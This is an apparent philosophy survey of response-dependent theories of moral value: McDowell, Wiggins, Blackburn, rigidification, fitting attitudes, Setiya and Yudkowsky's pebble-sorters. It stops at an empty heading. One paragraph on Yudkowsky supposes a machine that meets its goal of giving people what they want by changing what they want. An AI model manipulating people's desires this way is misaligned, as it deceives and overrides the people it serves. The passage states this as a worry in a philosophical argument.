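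At first, people group things because the things please, amuse, harm or annoy them, and they name the groups. A child might first hear "cruel" when someone pulls a cat's tail, and learn the word together with a kind of indignation. Then people begin to argue about the groups. Someone is indignant at a dentist for hurting a patient, and someone else points out that the dentist hurts people to help them, so the indignation is out of place. The property has now become a standard for the response. The response can also change what people notice in the property. Someone who has learned to be indignant at a pulled tail may come to feel something similar about a child left off a party list, and see that an act can be cruel without anyone being touched. After enough of this, people can no longer explain either cruelty or the response without mentioning the other.

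McDowell and Wiggins make their strongest claims about only some moral judgements. McDowell borrows Wiggins's distinction between valuations, such as "that was cruel", and practical judgements about what to do. He defends the possibility of truth for valuations and leaves it open for practical judgements. So even if Ruth is right that the joke was cruel, it is a further question whether she was right to leave the table. Wiggins also offers a way to fix values by the responses people actually have, which matters when those responses change.

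### Training a sensibility and earning the truth

On this view, people acquire a sensibility much as they do an ear for music. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, use McDowell's comparison with jazz. A beginner hears noise until training gives him the concepts to hear phrases, quotations and jokes in it. They stress that such training includes giving reasons, pointing to examples and demonstrating, so it is not a substitute for rational argument. If Carl asked why the impression was cruel, Ruth might remind him of a time when people laughed at him for something he couldn't help, or ask him to compare mocking a stammer with mocking an affected accent. But if McDowell is right, she couldn't give him a rule that settles every new case.

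The people who train a sensibility can also be wrong, and they can correct it only with other judgements of the same general kind. Someone who admires a stern schoolmaster may consider the word "cruel" and find that it fits him better than "strict", using one ethical concept to correct their use of another. McDowell says that such scrutiny need never involve stepping outside the ethical point of view altogether.

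Blackburn objects that this makes truth too easy to claim. He wants people to earn the right to call moral judgements true, and McDowell accepts the demand. Both reject the kind of intuitionism that adds moral facts to the world and credits us with a faculty for perceiving them without explaining how it works. Blackburn's own account of moral truth starts with attitudes, which come from sensibilities. People approve or disapprove of one another's sensibilities and argue about these evaluations. A moral judgement counts as true if the sensibility behind it stands up to criticism. The standards for this criticism include consistency and, on McDowell's reading of Blackburn, how well moral thinking supports cooperation and social order.

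McDowell illustrates what he thinks is the real threat to moral truth with Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that modern moral language has decayed until nobody can distinguish giving a person reasons from manipulating him. If MacIntyre were right, calling a moral claim "true" would only be a way of agreeing with somebody. Earning the right to talk of moral truth means showing that he is wrong, and that our moral concepts are rich enough to let us distinguish a change of mind for good reasons from one that someone has engineered. McDowell sees no reason not to use moral concepts in showing this. Similarly, critics who want to rank senses of humour can start from their best understanding of what is funny, without first finding a standard that someone with no sense of humour would accept.

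McDowell doesn't promise that the attempt will succeed. A critic who ranks senses of humour may only be presenting his own taste as a standard, and the people he calls blunt will say so. Any single verdict can also be questioned. McDowell rejects only the demand that we suspend all our moral verdicts at once and then justify them without relying on any of them.

Blackburn answers that this avoids a plain explanatory task. He wants an explanation of how facts about cruelty or humour fit among other kinds of fact, and how people come to know them, so that Ruth could claim that she wouldn't have thought the joke cruel if it hadn't been. McDowell replies that she can claim this if she wouldn't have thought the joke cruel without good reasons. Blackburn refuses to count such reasons because he has already decided that the world contains no values, and McDowell asks how he knows this. But McDowell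 agrees that an account of how ethics relates to the world that scientists describe would be welcome, and that the benefits of cooperation help to explain why people bring up children to have moral feelings at all.

One worry is that practitioners of almost anything could vindicate it by its own standards. Astrologers have standards for a good horoscope and criticise one another's mistakes. Astrology fails anyway, because astrologers make predictions that other people can check. Moral judgements seldom predict anything, so they avoid that kind of failure but also lack the support that successful predictions would bring. McDowell complains that projectivists can't check their mechanism for producing values without using it, and Sasaki suspects that the same is true of McDowell's evaluative point of view. McDowell would probably agree but say that this is a problem only for people who promised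 an independent check. That leaves him with weaker assurance than most people want about whether cruelty is wrong.

### The circle

According to the theory, a joke is funny if and only if it merits amusement, and amusement is finding something funny. A person who understood neither "funny" nor "amusement" would learn nothing from this.

Wiggins accepts that his account is circular but denies that this matters, because he never offered a definition of the concept in terms of others. Nobody could explain buying to a person who had no idea of selling, but we can say a good deal about how the two are related, and some of it might be informative. The circular formula is informative in the same way. Anyone who accepts it must deny both that a joke is funny just because most people laugh and that it could be funny without any connection to amusement.

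The formula does become empty if the response is only a judgement. Patkowski gives a version on which a thing has a value if and only if it merits being judged to have it. The same is true of squareness, since a square tile merits being judged square. The response has to include something more, such as a feeling. Amusement plausibly does, because people can be helplessly amused by something they judge not to be funny. But if amusement contains a feeling that people can recognise without judging anything funny, projectivists may be able to use that feeling as their starting point. McDowell needs a response that contains enough feeling to keep the formula from being trivial, but also so much thought that no one can describe it without the relevant concept, such as the funny. Such responses may well exist, but he says little to show that moral disapproval is one of them.

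Jonathan Dancy objected that a merited response could only mean the response a thing would get in ideal conditions, which would turn merit back into a tendency to cause a response. Patkowski points out that McDowell does not privilege any set of conditions. On her reading, we settle what a thing merits by ordinary moral reasoning, which rests on the responses of a particular community and of the human species. This answers Dancy, but McDowell's account then depends on which community is meant.

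### How colours and values differ

Blackburn's contribution to the same 1985 volume contains a list of ways in which values are unlike colours. Four of them matter here.

- People who understand "cruel" know that two acts can't differ only in that one of them is cruel. There must be some other difference that makes it so. People can understand "red" perfectly well without knowing that a thing's colour depends on its other features.
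- Scientists know a lot about how eyes detect colours, and nobody has found an organ that detects values.
- If human eyes changed so that blue things came to look red to everyone, it would be reasonable to say that blue things had become red. If everyone came to think it fine to mistreat animals, that would not make it fine. People would simply have become worse.
- Somebody who takes no interest in colours may have nothing wrong with him, whereas indifference to cruelty is a fault.

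The idea of merit explains most of these differences. If an act merits indignation, it does so because of what it is like, so any act exactly like it in other respects merits indignation too. That explains the first difference. The second is not a problem for McDowell, who thinks that we know about values by being responsive to reasons. The third is a strong objection to the dispositional account, but a change in what people feel does not automatically change what acts deserve. There is still a puzzle about who would be right once everyone had changed, because the new majority would also claim to see what merits what. The fourth follows from the difference between causing and meriting, since we can criticise a person for failing to respond as a thing deserves.

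The more differences these replies use merit to explain, the less the comparison with colours supports the theory, and nothing about colours could help anyone understand merit. Mackie would have found it strange that a joke could merit indignation from Carl, who feels none and has no wish to. McDowell's best answer to Mackie is the example of fear, because nobody finds it strange that an adder should merit fear. But most people want to avoid being bitten, whereas Carl's amusement may not threaten anything he wants.

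### What the responses still do

Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, doubts that moral qualities are response-dependent. He states McDowell's proposal as the claim that moral qualities are "dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents", and Patkowski notes that McDowell had not, to Cuneo's knowledge, disowned this reading. The proposal combines two conditions, that an act is disposed to elicit a response and that the response is merited, and either can hold without the other. If everybody in a town has grown so used to public floggings that no one is disposed to feel anything about them, and the floggings are still cruel, then cruelty doesn't require the disposition. If the people of another town are indignant at left-handed writing, they have the disposition, but left-handed writing still isn't wrong. In both towns, the moral quality of the act seems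 to depend entirely on which responses it merits, and not on how people actually respond.

A robust realist could then accept the whole formula. She would agree that cruel acts merit indignation, but say that they merit it because they are wrong, and that their wrongness doesn't depend on anybody's feelings. McDowell can't refute her with the formula, since it is true on both views. He has to rely on the claim that we can't understand cruelty apart from the response. But that is a claim about understanding, and she may reply that a property can exist independently of us even if we can think about it only through our feelings. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a similar tension between reading McDowell in a way that preserves his realism and reading him in a way that answers Mackie.

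The best reply on McDowell's behalf is that the floggings merit indignation from beings who are capable of it. The people of the first town have lost a human capacity that they could regain, and we describe what they fail to see in terms of that capacity. This reply would not work for creatures who never had the capacity.

### The charge of complacency

If only people with the right sensibility can see some moral facts, they may be tempted to dismiss their critics as blind. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn objects that McDowell's theory encourages this kind of conservative and self-serving complacency. Ross and Turner defend McDowell even though they mostly agree with Blackburn about what moral judgements are, which makes them unusually disinterested defenders.

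Blackburn and McDowell disagree first about psychology. Blackburn thinks that moral thinking takes in a description of the situation and produces an attitude, and that we can always separate the two. In McDowell's theory, a single moral judgement both describes the situation as having a moral property and sets a goal. Philosophers call such a state a "besire", a cross between a belief and a desire.

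Blackburn's example is a boarding-school bully who teases Jimmy, a shy new boy. We see the teasing as wrong, while the bully sees it as just what shy boys need. If we and the bully are each perceiving a moral feature, he can say that his critics can't see what he sees, and Blackburn calls this a perfect defence. Blackburn thinks his own account does better because it lets us step back, describe the teasing neutrally and ask whether to approve of it. Ross and Turner add that the comparison with colour makes matters worse for McDowell. If one person sees a borderline shade as yellowish green and another sees it as pure green, there may be no physical fact to settle who is right, and neither has much reason to listen to the other.

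They first ask what McDowell or Blackburn would do about the bully. He probably shares our general view that teasing shy people is wrong but has let other motives override it, in which case he needs a good talking-to. If, unusually, he lacks the general view, McDowell would try to train his sensibility, while Blackburn would try to change the general goals that mediate between his description of Jimmy and his attitude to him. Both philosophers think culture produces sensibilities and goals and can change them, so they have about the same resources.

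But Blackburn complained that McDowell's theory gives the bully a reason not to listen, and equal resources don't answer that complaint. Ross and Turner therefore look at what McDowell means by a genuine feature. For Blackburn, someone who grasps a genuine feature grasps the world as it is apart from all of us, and can safely ignore objections. McDowell thinks the world can't be described apart from every sensibility. For him, a feature is genuine if it doesn't need anyone to be responding to it at the moment, and people discover new ones as their training goes on. Someone who believes this has no reason to suppose that his present view is final.

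The argument defeats the charge that sensibility theory does worse than its rival here, but it offers less reassurance about the bully. If what people see depends on their training, he can agree that his view is open to change and ask why ours would be an improvement. Ross and Turner acknowledge in a note that this seems to leave room for relativism, and rely on Simon Kirchin's argument that the rival theory is in no better position. They could have made more use of the idea of merit. When the bully says that Jimmy deserves teasing, he is claiming that shyness calls for it, so we can ask him why. He may give a bad answer or none, but he can't dismiss the question as misplaced, as he could if someone asked him why a tomato deserves to look red.

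The charge also applies to Ruth, who may be tempted to stop arguing with Carl and put his opinion down to a missing capacity. Nothing in McDowell's theory entitles her to do this before hearing what he has to say about the joke. He might have noticed something she hadn't, for example that the colleague had done the impression himself earlier in the evening and asked for more.

### Envy and the wrong kind of reason

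People can have good reasons for or against a feeling that have no bearing on whether its object deserves it. If a tyrant threatens to shoot hostages unless you admire him, you have a good reason to admire him, but he is no more admirable than before. Anyone who defines a value by the reasons for a response needs to exclude reasons like these.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have done most to explain which reasons bear on whether a response is deserved, and envy is one of their main examples. Suppose that your closest friend wins a prize you both wanted. Envying her might be unkind and might make you miserable, but neither fact shows that her prize isn't enviable. Envy is fitting if the other person really has something good that you lack, and it can be fitting even when a decent person would do her best not to feel it. In a 2000 paper, D'Arms and Jacobson gave the name "moralistic fallacy"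 to the inference that a feeling doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. McDowell had already remarked, in a note to his lecture, that humour in bad taste may still be extremely funny.

Carl may be right that the impression was brilliant and merited amusement, though it may also have been cruel. Ruth's indignation is no evidence that it wasn't funny. If she accuses him of missing a fact, it has to be that the impression also merited indignation, and she can't establish that by showing that he shouldn't have laughed.

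D'Arms and Jacobson differ from McDowell over the circle between emotion and value. They hold that some emotions are natural psychological kinds, which we can identify by how they feel and what they make people want to do. Envy is a painful sense of a rival's advantage that comes with an urge to catch up or to bring the rival down. We can describe it without using the concept of the enviable, and then ask whether a particular prize is worth that response. So D'Arms and Jacobson, unlike McDowell, give the emotion some explanatory priority over the value. A critic who doubts whether anything is enviable then has something definite to argue about.

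This method is difficult to extend to moral wrongness. Allan Gibbard tried to connect moral judgement with guilt, and James Harold reports D'Arms and Jacobson's objection. If guilt is the feeling of having done something morally wrong, the account of wrongness is circular. If guilt is instead a painful feeling with an urge to make amends, it may sometimes be rational to feel guilty about doing what one judges to be right. A careful driver who unavoidably kills a child who has run into the road may be in this position. A theorist who says that an act is wrong if and only if it merits guilt has to call this driver a wrongdoer or explain why his guilt doesn't fit.

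The central cases in D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023) are narrower than McDowell's. D'Arms describes the book's subject as an important and neglected range of human values, such as the funny, the shameful and the enviable. Olson's (2023) review describes it as the product of a long collaboration that covers large parts of the philosophy of emotion and value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* separates such theories, which rely on particular sentiments, from more ambitious ones that try to explain all value in terms of a general attitude such as desire or approval. It traces the revival of these theories to the quarrel between McDowell and Wiggins on one side and Blackburn and Gibbard on the other, and adds that the metaethical differences between the two sides now seem less significant than their similarities.

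Vida Yao (2024) is more sceptical about the similarities between sensibility theory and D'Arms and Jacobson's project, which Yao calls apparent. Both hold that emotions matter to ethical life, that value is centred on human beings, and that people must earn the right to talk of moral truth. But they differ over how people can earn it. McDowell wants people to use all the ethical concepts they have, while D'Arms and Jacobson look for part of their support in psychology, which an outsider could study. Carl could learn from a textbook what envy is and what sets it off. He would still have to decide whether the prize was worth envying, and he could learn that from a textbook only if its author had some view about which prizes are worth having.

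## Whose responses fix the moral facts

Blackburn described a world that came to accept the maltreatment of animals as one in which "everyone has deteriorated". Yates imagines the change happening overnight. People go to bed disapproving of cruelty to animals and wake up approving of it, while the animals suffer just as they did the day before. Anyone who explains wrongness by the responses of normal people has trouble reaching Blackburn's verdict, because normal people now approve of the cruelty.

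### Holding the responses fixed

Yates writes out his formulas for "good" and "red". For "wrong", the plain formula would be:

x is wrong if and only if, in normal conditions, x tends to cause moral disapproval in normal observers.

After the overnight change, cruelty to animals no longer tends to cause disapproval in normal observers, so on this formula it is no longer wrong. The usual repair is rigidification, which means fixing a property by the responses people actually have now, so that it stays the same if responses change. Yates credits the idea to Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone, who published it in 1980. The rigid formula would be:

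x is wrong if and only if, in conditions that are actually normal, x tends to cause moral disapproval in observers who are actually normal.

The rigid formula refers only to real people, so it implies that cruelty is still wrong in the imagined world where people wake up approving of it, and that they have stopped noticing. The same change works for colour. If surgeons swapped everyone's experiences of red and green tonight, the plain formula would make grass red tomorrow, but on the rigid formula grass would still be green and would merely look red. Yates isn't troubled by the plain formula's implication about grass, but he is less sure about accepting its implication about cruelty.

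Rigidification does only part of what most people want, because it protects moral mistakes as well as moral facts against later changes of feeling. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, starts from the thought that slavery was immoral when many people believed it permissible and would still be immoral if everyone came to accept it. If people now disapprove of slavery, the rigid formula guarantees that it would still be immoral if everyone came to accept it. But suppose that the members of a slave-owning society, few of whom felt any disapproval, had adopted the formula. They would have fixed "wrong" by their own responses, and when their grandchildren turned against slavery, they would have concluded that their grandchildren had morally deteriorated.

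### Red, bitter and good

Railton (1998), in *Red, Bitter, Good*, is sympathetic to comparing values with colours. He points out that a being could be fully rational without colour vision, and that this alone doesn't show that colour judgements misrepresent the world. But he opposes rigidifying "good". As Yates reports the argument, Railton thinks "good" behaves more like "bitter" than "red". For genetic reasons, the chemical phenylthiocarbamide tastes bitter to some people and is tasteless to others. Nobody feels a need to decide which group is right, and the chemical is bitter for the first group but not for the second.

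Yates gives a simplified version of Railton's main example. Human beings have come to reproduce by cloning and no longer attach any moral importance to biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, but they grew up apart and don't know they are related. One day they share a taxi with a third man, Bill, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill than to Ethan. Railton seems to expect us to feel some approval of a conversation between Ed and Ethan, because they are kin. If so, the rigid formula makes that the better conversation and implies that people in the future have lost their sense of the value of kinship. But Railton also expects us to agree that it would be better, from Ed's point of view, for Ed to talk to Bill. He concludes that a value can exist for one group and not for another, which suggests a third formula. For "wrong" it would be:

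x is wrong for population P if and only if, in normal conditions, x tends to cause moral disapproval in normal members of P.

A defender of rigidification can explain the taxi case without this formula. Our actual responses take other people's feelings into account. Most of us approve of people having conversations they find fulfilling, and when we learn that kinship means nothing to Ed, we may well approve of his talking to Bill. So the rigid formula can give Railton's answer, because it holds fixed our responses to Ed's situation, which includes his indifference to kinship.

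The example is also appealing partly because everyone affected belongs to the same population. If Ed and Ethan don't care about kinship, ignoring it doesn't harm them. The animals in Blackburn's example don't belong to the population whose approval counts, but they still mind the cruelty. On the third formula, cruelty to animals is not wrong for any population whose normal members approve of it. Sean Holland finds this unacceptable, and it is hard to see how the taxi example makes it easier to accept.

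### Whether rigidifying makes morality objective

Vallentyne compares the formulas by asking what wrongness would be on each. On one common non-rigid account, the wrongness of an act depends on how the agent's own society would respond to it at that time. This account faces what he calls the problem of depraved reactions. If a change in the atmosphere made a society approve of torture for fun, torture for fun would be permissible there. Vallentyne thinks such an account may still be suitable for judging people by their own standards, which we sometimes want to do. A theorist can also reduce the problem by counting only informed and benevolent responses. The account remains non-rigid as long as the verdict still depends partly on the feelings members of the society happen to have.

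On rigid accounts, the same responders judge every act, whoever does it and whenever. Firth's ideal observer theory is an example, because its observer never changes. Another example fixes the responders as the speaker's own society at the time of speaking. Vallentyne argues that wrongness on any such account does not depend on responses at all:

1. The responders must be responding to features of the act, because otherwise its wrongness would have nothing to do with what the act was like. So there is some feature, or some list of features, that draws their disapproval. The list might include causing pain, deceiving people and breaking agreements.
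2. Because the account fixes the responders and their dispositions, the list is the same in every possible situation. Necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has a feature on the list.
3. Properties that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are the same property.
4. So wrongness is the property of having some feature on the list, and an act can have that property whatever anyone feels.

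Vallentyne compares wrongness with water. People pick out water as the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers, but the stuff they pick out is H2O. Water would still be H2O if the rivers ran with something else. Likewise, our disapproval may help us pick out a property without being part of it. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are response-dependent only about the meaning of "wrong" and are a form of objectivism about wrongness itself. He counts Lewis among the defenders of rigid accounts, although Lewis called his own theory subjectivist.

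The argument depends heavily on the third step, which Vallentyne openly says is part of what he means by a property. On a finer-grained view, a glass's fragility isn't the same thing as the molecular structure that makes it fragile, even if the two always go together. Spencer Smith argues in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024) that response-dependent properties should not be identified with their grounds.

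Brynjarsdóttir objects to the comparison with water. Saul Kripke, from whom Vallentyne borrows it, was distinguishing two kinds of term, and terms of both kinds can refer to the same thing. So it isn't clear how a similar distinction among words for properties could divide the properties themselves into objective and subjective ones. But she doesn't reject rigidification, and she reaches much the same result in a different way. If redness is whatever property causes a sensation of red in human beings as they are today, then things could be red tomorrow even if a disaster killed everyone overnight.

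Lewis thought that rigidifying made the worry behind Blackburn's case harder to express without removing it. We might have been disposed to value seasickness, and we would then have used "value" as we do now, to commend what we were disposed to value. Vallentyne can grant this. Each thing on his list is objective, but the list is the list for "wrong" only because of how people happen to respond. A robust realist wants more, because on Vallentyne's account, discovering that cruelty belongs on the list is partly discovering something about ourselves.

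### A later population

Suppose that in a thousand years the Earth is inhabited by beings who reason well but feel differently from us. They enjoy seeing anyone mocked for a weakness, themselves included, and they feel about secrecy much as we feel about cruelty. They would laugh at the impression of the stammer and be appalled by a surprise birthday party. The table shows what each formula implies about these two acts when someone performs them in that society.

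| How the formula chooses responders | Who is speaking | Mocking a stammer | Secretly planning a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is normal at the time of the act | Anyone | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Whoever is normal at the speaker's own time | One of us | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Whoever is normal at the speaker's own time | One of them | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Whoever was normal when people first used the word | Anyone | Wrong | Not wrong |
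| A named population | Anyone | Wrong for us, not for them | Wrong for them, not for us |

The word "actual" excluded the imaginary people who changed overnight, but it can't exclude these minds, because if they are going to exist, they are as actual as we are. A rigid formula therefore has to mention a time as well, and the second and third rows show the result. When we say the joke is wrong, we say something true that the later minds have missed, but they also say something true when they say it isn't wrong, because their "wrong" refers to their own responses. Vallentyne notes that on this kind of account "wrong" works like "I" and "now", and that "abortion is wrong" may express different propositions at different times.

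On the first and last rows, the later minds have their own moral facts, and people are the outsiders. Ruth could attend the planning of the surprise party, know everything about it and see nothing wrong. Like Carl, she could learn that the others were indignant but perhaps not see what there was to be indignant about.

The rigid formula favors us less than it first appears. Everyone can agree that the joke draws disapproval from people like us and not from people like them, and if each side fixes "wrong" by its own responses, the remaining difference is only one of vocabulary. Vallentyne mentions that the word could instead be fixed permanently by its first use, which gives the fourth row. If the later minds inherited "wrong" from us, they would still be talking about our list and would be making many mistakes, but if they had come from another planet with their own language, they would be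 making none. It would be odd if whether they were mistaken depended on where they got the word.

Holland thinks that results like these refute the dispositional theory. He imagines that people on Earth judge actions good only if they are done out of duty, while people on a distant copy of Earth judge them good only if they have good consequences. If each community's word "good" refers rigidly to that community's responses, the two words mean different things, and the communities don't really disagree. Yet their dispute looks just like the one between philosophers of duty and philosophers of consequences on Earth. Mark LeBar replies that the two peoples must differ in some non-moral way, such as temperament. If the difference doesn't justify the others' judgements, he thinks, we needn't worry that they disagree with us. If it does, it would be chauvinistic to insist on fixing value by our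 temperament rather than theirs. But LeBar needs to explain what "justify" means. If it means justified by our own responses, the others' judgements will fail too easily, and if it means justified by something independent of everybody's responses, the dispositional theory no longer explains all of value.

The problem already arises today, because Carl is one of us. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses what to say if "we" turn out not to share a single set of responses. On Vallentyne's simple version of the formula, an act is wrong if every suitable responder would disapprove of it and permissible if every one would approve of it. If Carl counts as suitable, the joke is neither wrong nor permissible. Vallentyne can tolerate a few such acts, but not many.

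### Merit and the choice of responders

On McDowell's version, which differs somewhat from both formulas, x would be wrong if and only if x merits disapproval, with no reference to a population or a date. When Ruth imagines the world that changed overnight and says that cruelty would still be wrong there, she uses her sensibility to judge the case, but she isn't talking about anyone's sensibility. So she reaches the same verdict as the rigid formula without tying wrongness to the people of her own time. A reformer in the slave-owning society could also say, correctly, that slavery merited an indignation that hardly anyone felt, whereas his claim would be false on a rigid formula fixed by his neighbours' responses.

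She can also ask how a change of feeling came about. People haven't learned anything if something in the air altered their brains, but perhaps they have if they stopped laughing at public floggings because somebody made them attend to the person on the scaffold. Neither formula captures this difference, because both depend only on which responses people have. McDowell can give it great importance because he counts reasons as part of the training.

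The later minds are harder for him, since they may have reached their horror of secrecy through centuries of careful argument. If there is one correct answer about which responses things merit, then either they or we are blind to it. But nothing in either sensibility settles which of us is blind, and the answer starts to look like the robust realist's kind of fact, which does not depend on anyone's responses. If merit is instead relative to a sensibility, the view becomes a version of Railton's formula with "deserves" in place of "tends to cause", and cruelty does not deserve disapproval from those who have learned to enjoy it.

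Wiggins takes a position in between. He ties the standard to our actual responses, after people have scrutinised them together, but denies that this makes values relative. He points out that colour interests only creatures with something like our eyes, but a red pillar box isn't merely red for us. Similarly, perhaps only beings like us would ever have formed the concept of cruelty, but the joke really is cruel. The later minds would have their own concept, and a secret party really does fall under it. Each side would have facts that the other had no use for, and the two sets wouldn't contradict each other.

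This seems the best position for a sensibility theorist, though it means Ruth can no longer say that the later minds are mistaken about cruelty when they laugh. She can say that they have missed it, which may or may not give them a reason to stop laughing. There is also no sharp line between disagreeing about cruelty and having a different concept. One test is whether the two sides can still move each other by argument. If some of the later minds begin to hesitate when Ruth describes the colleague's evening, it makes sense to say that they were arguing about the same thing. It makes little sense to say so if nothing either side could mention would ever count as a reason for the other.

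### Knowledge and human nature

In *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), Kieran Setiya starts from knowledge and ends up at human nature. He argues that to know something, a person must have come to believe it by a reliable method, and it must be no accident that the method is reliable. He would deny, for example, that a man knows tomorrow's weather if his method of predicting it is reliable only by chance. It is hard to see how moral beliefs could meet this condition if moral facts were wholly independent of us and had no effect on what we believe. Upbringing and evolution would have given us our beliefs, and any match with the facts would be luck.

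In Setiya's solution, a trait is a virtue partly because human beings by nature come to think it one, so it is no accident that they tend to be right about virtue. "By nature" allows exceptions, just as human beings have thirty-two teeth although many people have fewer. The facts therefore don't depend on majority opinion or on the views of a particular society, and a whole community can be wrong if it has been badly brought up. Setiya concludes only that human nature has to be like this if we have ethical knowledge. He doesn't claim to have shown from biology or history that it is.

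This view treats human and non-human outsiders differently. Carl is human, so the facts about how human beings should live are also about his life, and his indifference is a defect, like a missing tooth. A rational being of another kind isn't defective by this standard. If its species has ethical beliefs by nature, the same reasoning would tie its ethical facts to its own nature, and it could know them by being a normal member of its species. It might learn our ethical facts, but only as facts about us, much as a zoologist learns what is good for bees. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin remarked that if people grew up in the conditions of hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

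How much other species' moral responses would differ from human ones depends on where the human ones come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) describes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that evolution prepared people to meet suffering with compassion and cheating with anger, because of the threats and opportunities their ancestors met in social life. Intelligent animals with solitary ancestors might have no such responses. Haidt's list also includes contempt for arrogant subordinates, which few people would count as a guide to virtue. Setiya can say that human beings don't believe in such contempt when nothing has gone wrong with them. But he then needs a way to tell what belongs to human nature from what distorts it, and he can't pick out the distortions simply by asking which beliefs are false.

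### The pebble-sorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, applied similar ideas to AI in a series of blog posts in 2008. In one, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, he imagines a species that cares above all about making heaps of the correct size. Its members have fought wars over which sizes are correct. They think that heaps of seven or thirteen are plainly right and a heap of eight is plainly wrong. One of them might defend a heap of ninety-one until somebody laid it out in seven rows of thirteen. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, although the pebble-sorters have never put it that way. Some of them are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out which heaps are correct and build them.

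A machine could certainly find the primes, but it is a mistake to think that intelligence alone would make it want to pile up pebbles. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they expect a very intelligent machine to be good. On his account, "right" refers to the answer to a particular, very complicated question, which includes concern for life, happiness, freedom and much else, and which people ask because of how their minds evolved. The pebble-sorters ask a different question, so we don't disagree with them about what is right or about heaps.

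The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the view was that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it would allow what he should do to change if someone altered his brain. He thought "should" referred to a fixed question, whose answer would stay the same just as the sum of two and three stays the same if someone rewires a calculator. This is the choice between the plain formula and the rigid one, and he thought it mattered in practice because a machine whose goal was to bring about whatever people want could succeed by changing what they want. If it changed what people want for animals, it would bring about Blackburn's case on purpose.

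Ord's summary would place Yudkowsky's account with theories that appeal to an idealised version of the agent, such as Lewis's. Some readers call it subjectivism with the responses rigidified, and others compare it to Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, on which moral words refer to whatever natural properties play the roles that mature moral opinion assigns to them. Yudkowsky rejected the charge of relativism. He said that torture is wrong, but not because human beings think so, and that human minds merely happen to be the ones that ask about wrongness. Vallentyne would call this objectivism. Lewis would probably still have worried about the case in which people are disposed to value seasickness.

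The account also assumes that human beings are all asking roughly the same question. Yudkowsky's reason was that evolution gives complex mental machinery to a whole species, not just a few of its members, and Setiya could use this biological claim too. It makes deep differences between people unlikely, but people with the same machinery could still reach different answers after different upbringings. The pebble-sorters are also an easy case because a single arithmetical pattern unites their correct heaps, so an outsider can sort heaps better than they can. Cruel acts may share no such pattern.

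## Whether an outsider could learn to apply moral concepts

If the word "cruel" followed a pattern, as the pebble-sorters' word "correct" does, Carl could learn it and sort jokes correctly without feeling anything about them. McDowell argued in two early papers that there may be no such pattern, and some philosophers have since concluded that an outsider would fail even to sort cases correctly.

### Kindness without a rule

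McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of us. A kind person notices that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort, and misses a pleasant party to talk to him. Unlike a lioness defending her cubs from instinct, the kind person acts for a reason, namely that the situation calls for it. He need not think of his action as kind, only as the thing to do, and an observer can later sort his actions into kind and fair ones.

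This sensitivity must cover more than people's feelings. Suppose a manager gives Tom the promotion that Ann has earned, because Tom would be upset not to get it. The manager has spared Tom's feelings, but if kindness is a virtue, and virtues lead people to act rightly, this was not kindness. A kind person must be able to tell when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others, and that the names of the virtues mark differences within a single complex sensitivity. If so, an outsider can't master moral concepts one at a time.

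McDowell thinks that no adult's moral outlook could be written down as a list of general principles. If it could, an outsider given the list could apply it to the facts as a good person would. The outsider would know that one should comfort friends in trouble, see that a friend was in trouble, and conclude that he should comfort her. But in McDowell's view, however carefully a person drew up the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. This wouldn't necessarily be because she had changed her mind, but because her outlook had never quite fitted the rules.

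Philosophers call this claim uncodifiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Aristotle as a forefather of the view because he thought moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". The claim leaves room for useful rules of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism* says that on the most defensible version of particularism, there may even be some true moral principles, but they are at best crutches, and a good judge needs far more than a grasp of them.

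### Adding two

McDowell thinks people resist uncodifiability because they assume that anyone who goes on in the same way from case to case must be following a rule that could be stated. If there is no rule behind Ruth's use of "cruel", they suspect she is just saying whatever she feels like. He replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and nobody can persuade him that he has done anything different.

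Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted both what the teacher meant and what the pupil went on to do. If he had said "I'm adding 2 each time", that would have fitted both too. So no run of correct answers can show that the pupil has a mechanism that guarantees the rest. McDowell thinks teachers are right to be confident that their pupils will write 1002, but that their confidence rests on people's tendency to find the same things similar. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who attributes this agreement to shared interests and feelings, and to a shared sense of what is funny or outrageous. If even arithmetic depends on such agreement, it is no objection to moral judgement that it does too.

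McDowell uses the same idea to explain how children learn moral words. An adult shows a child a few examples of kindness and talks a little about why they are kind, and the child then recognises new ones. This is remarkable, but it would be at least as remarkable if the child had worked out from those examples a universal formula that no adult can state. McDowell prefers to say that, among people who share a nature and way of life, such teaching changes which similarities they notice.

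The example of adding 2 applies to every concept, so it can't show that moral concepts are harder for an outsider to learn than numbers are, and an outsider who reasons well can already count. McDowell does say in a note that ethics, unlike mathematics, has many hard cases, meaning disputes over whether a concept applies that argument can't settle. He takes them to show that people only partly share the underlying sense of similarity.

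### The argument from the outsider

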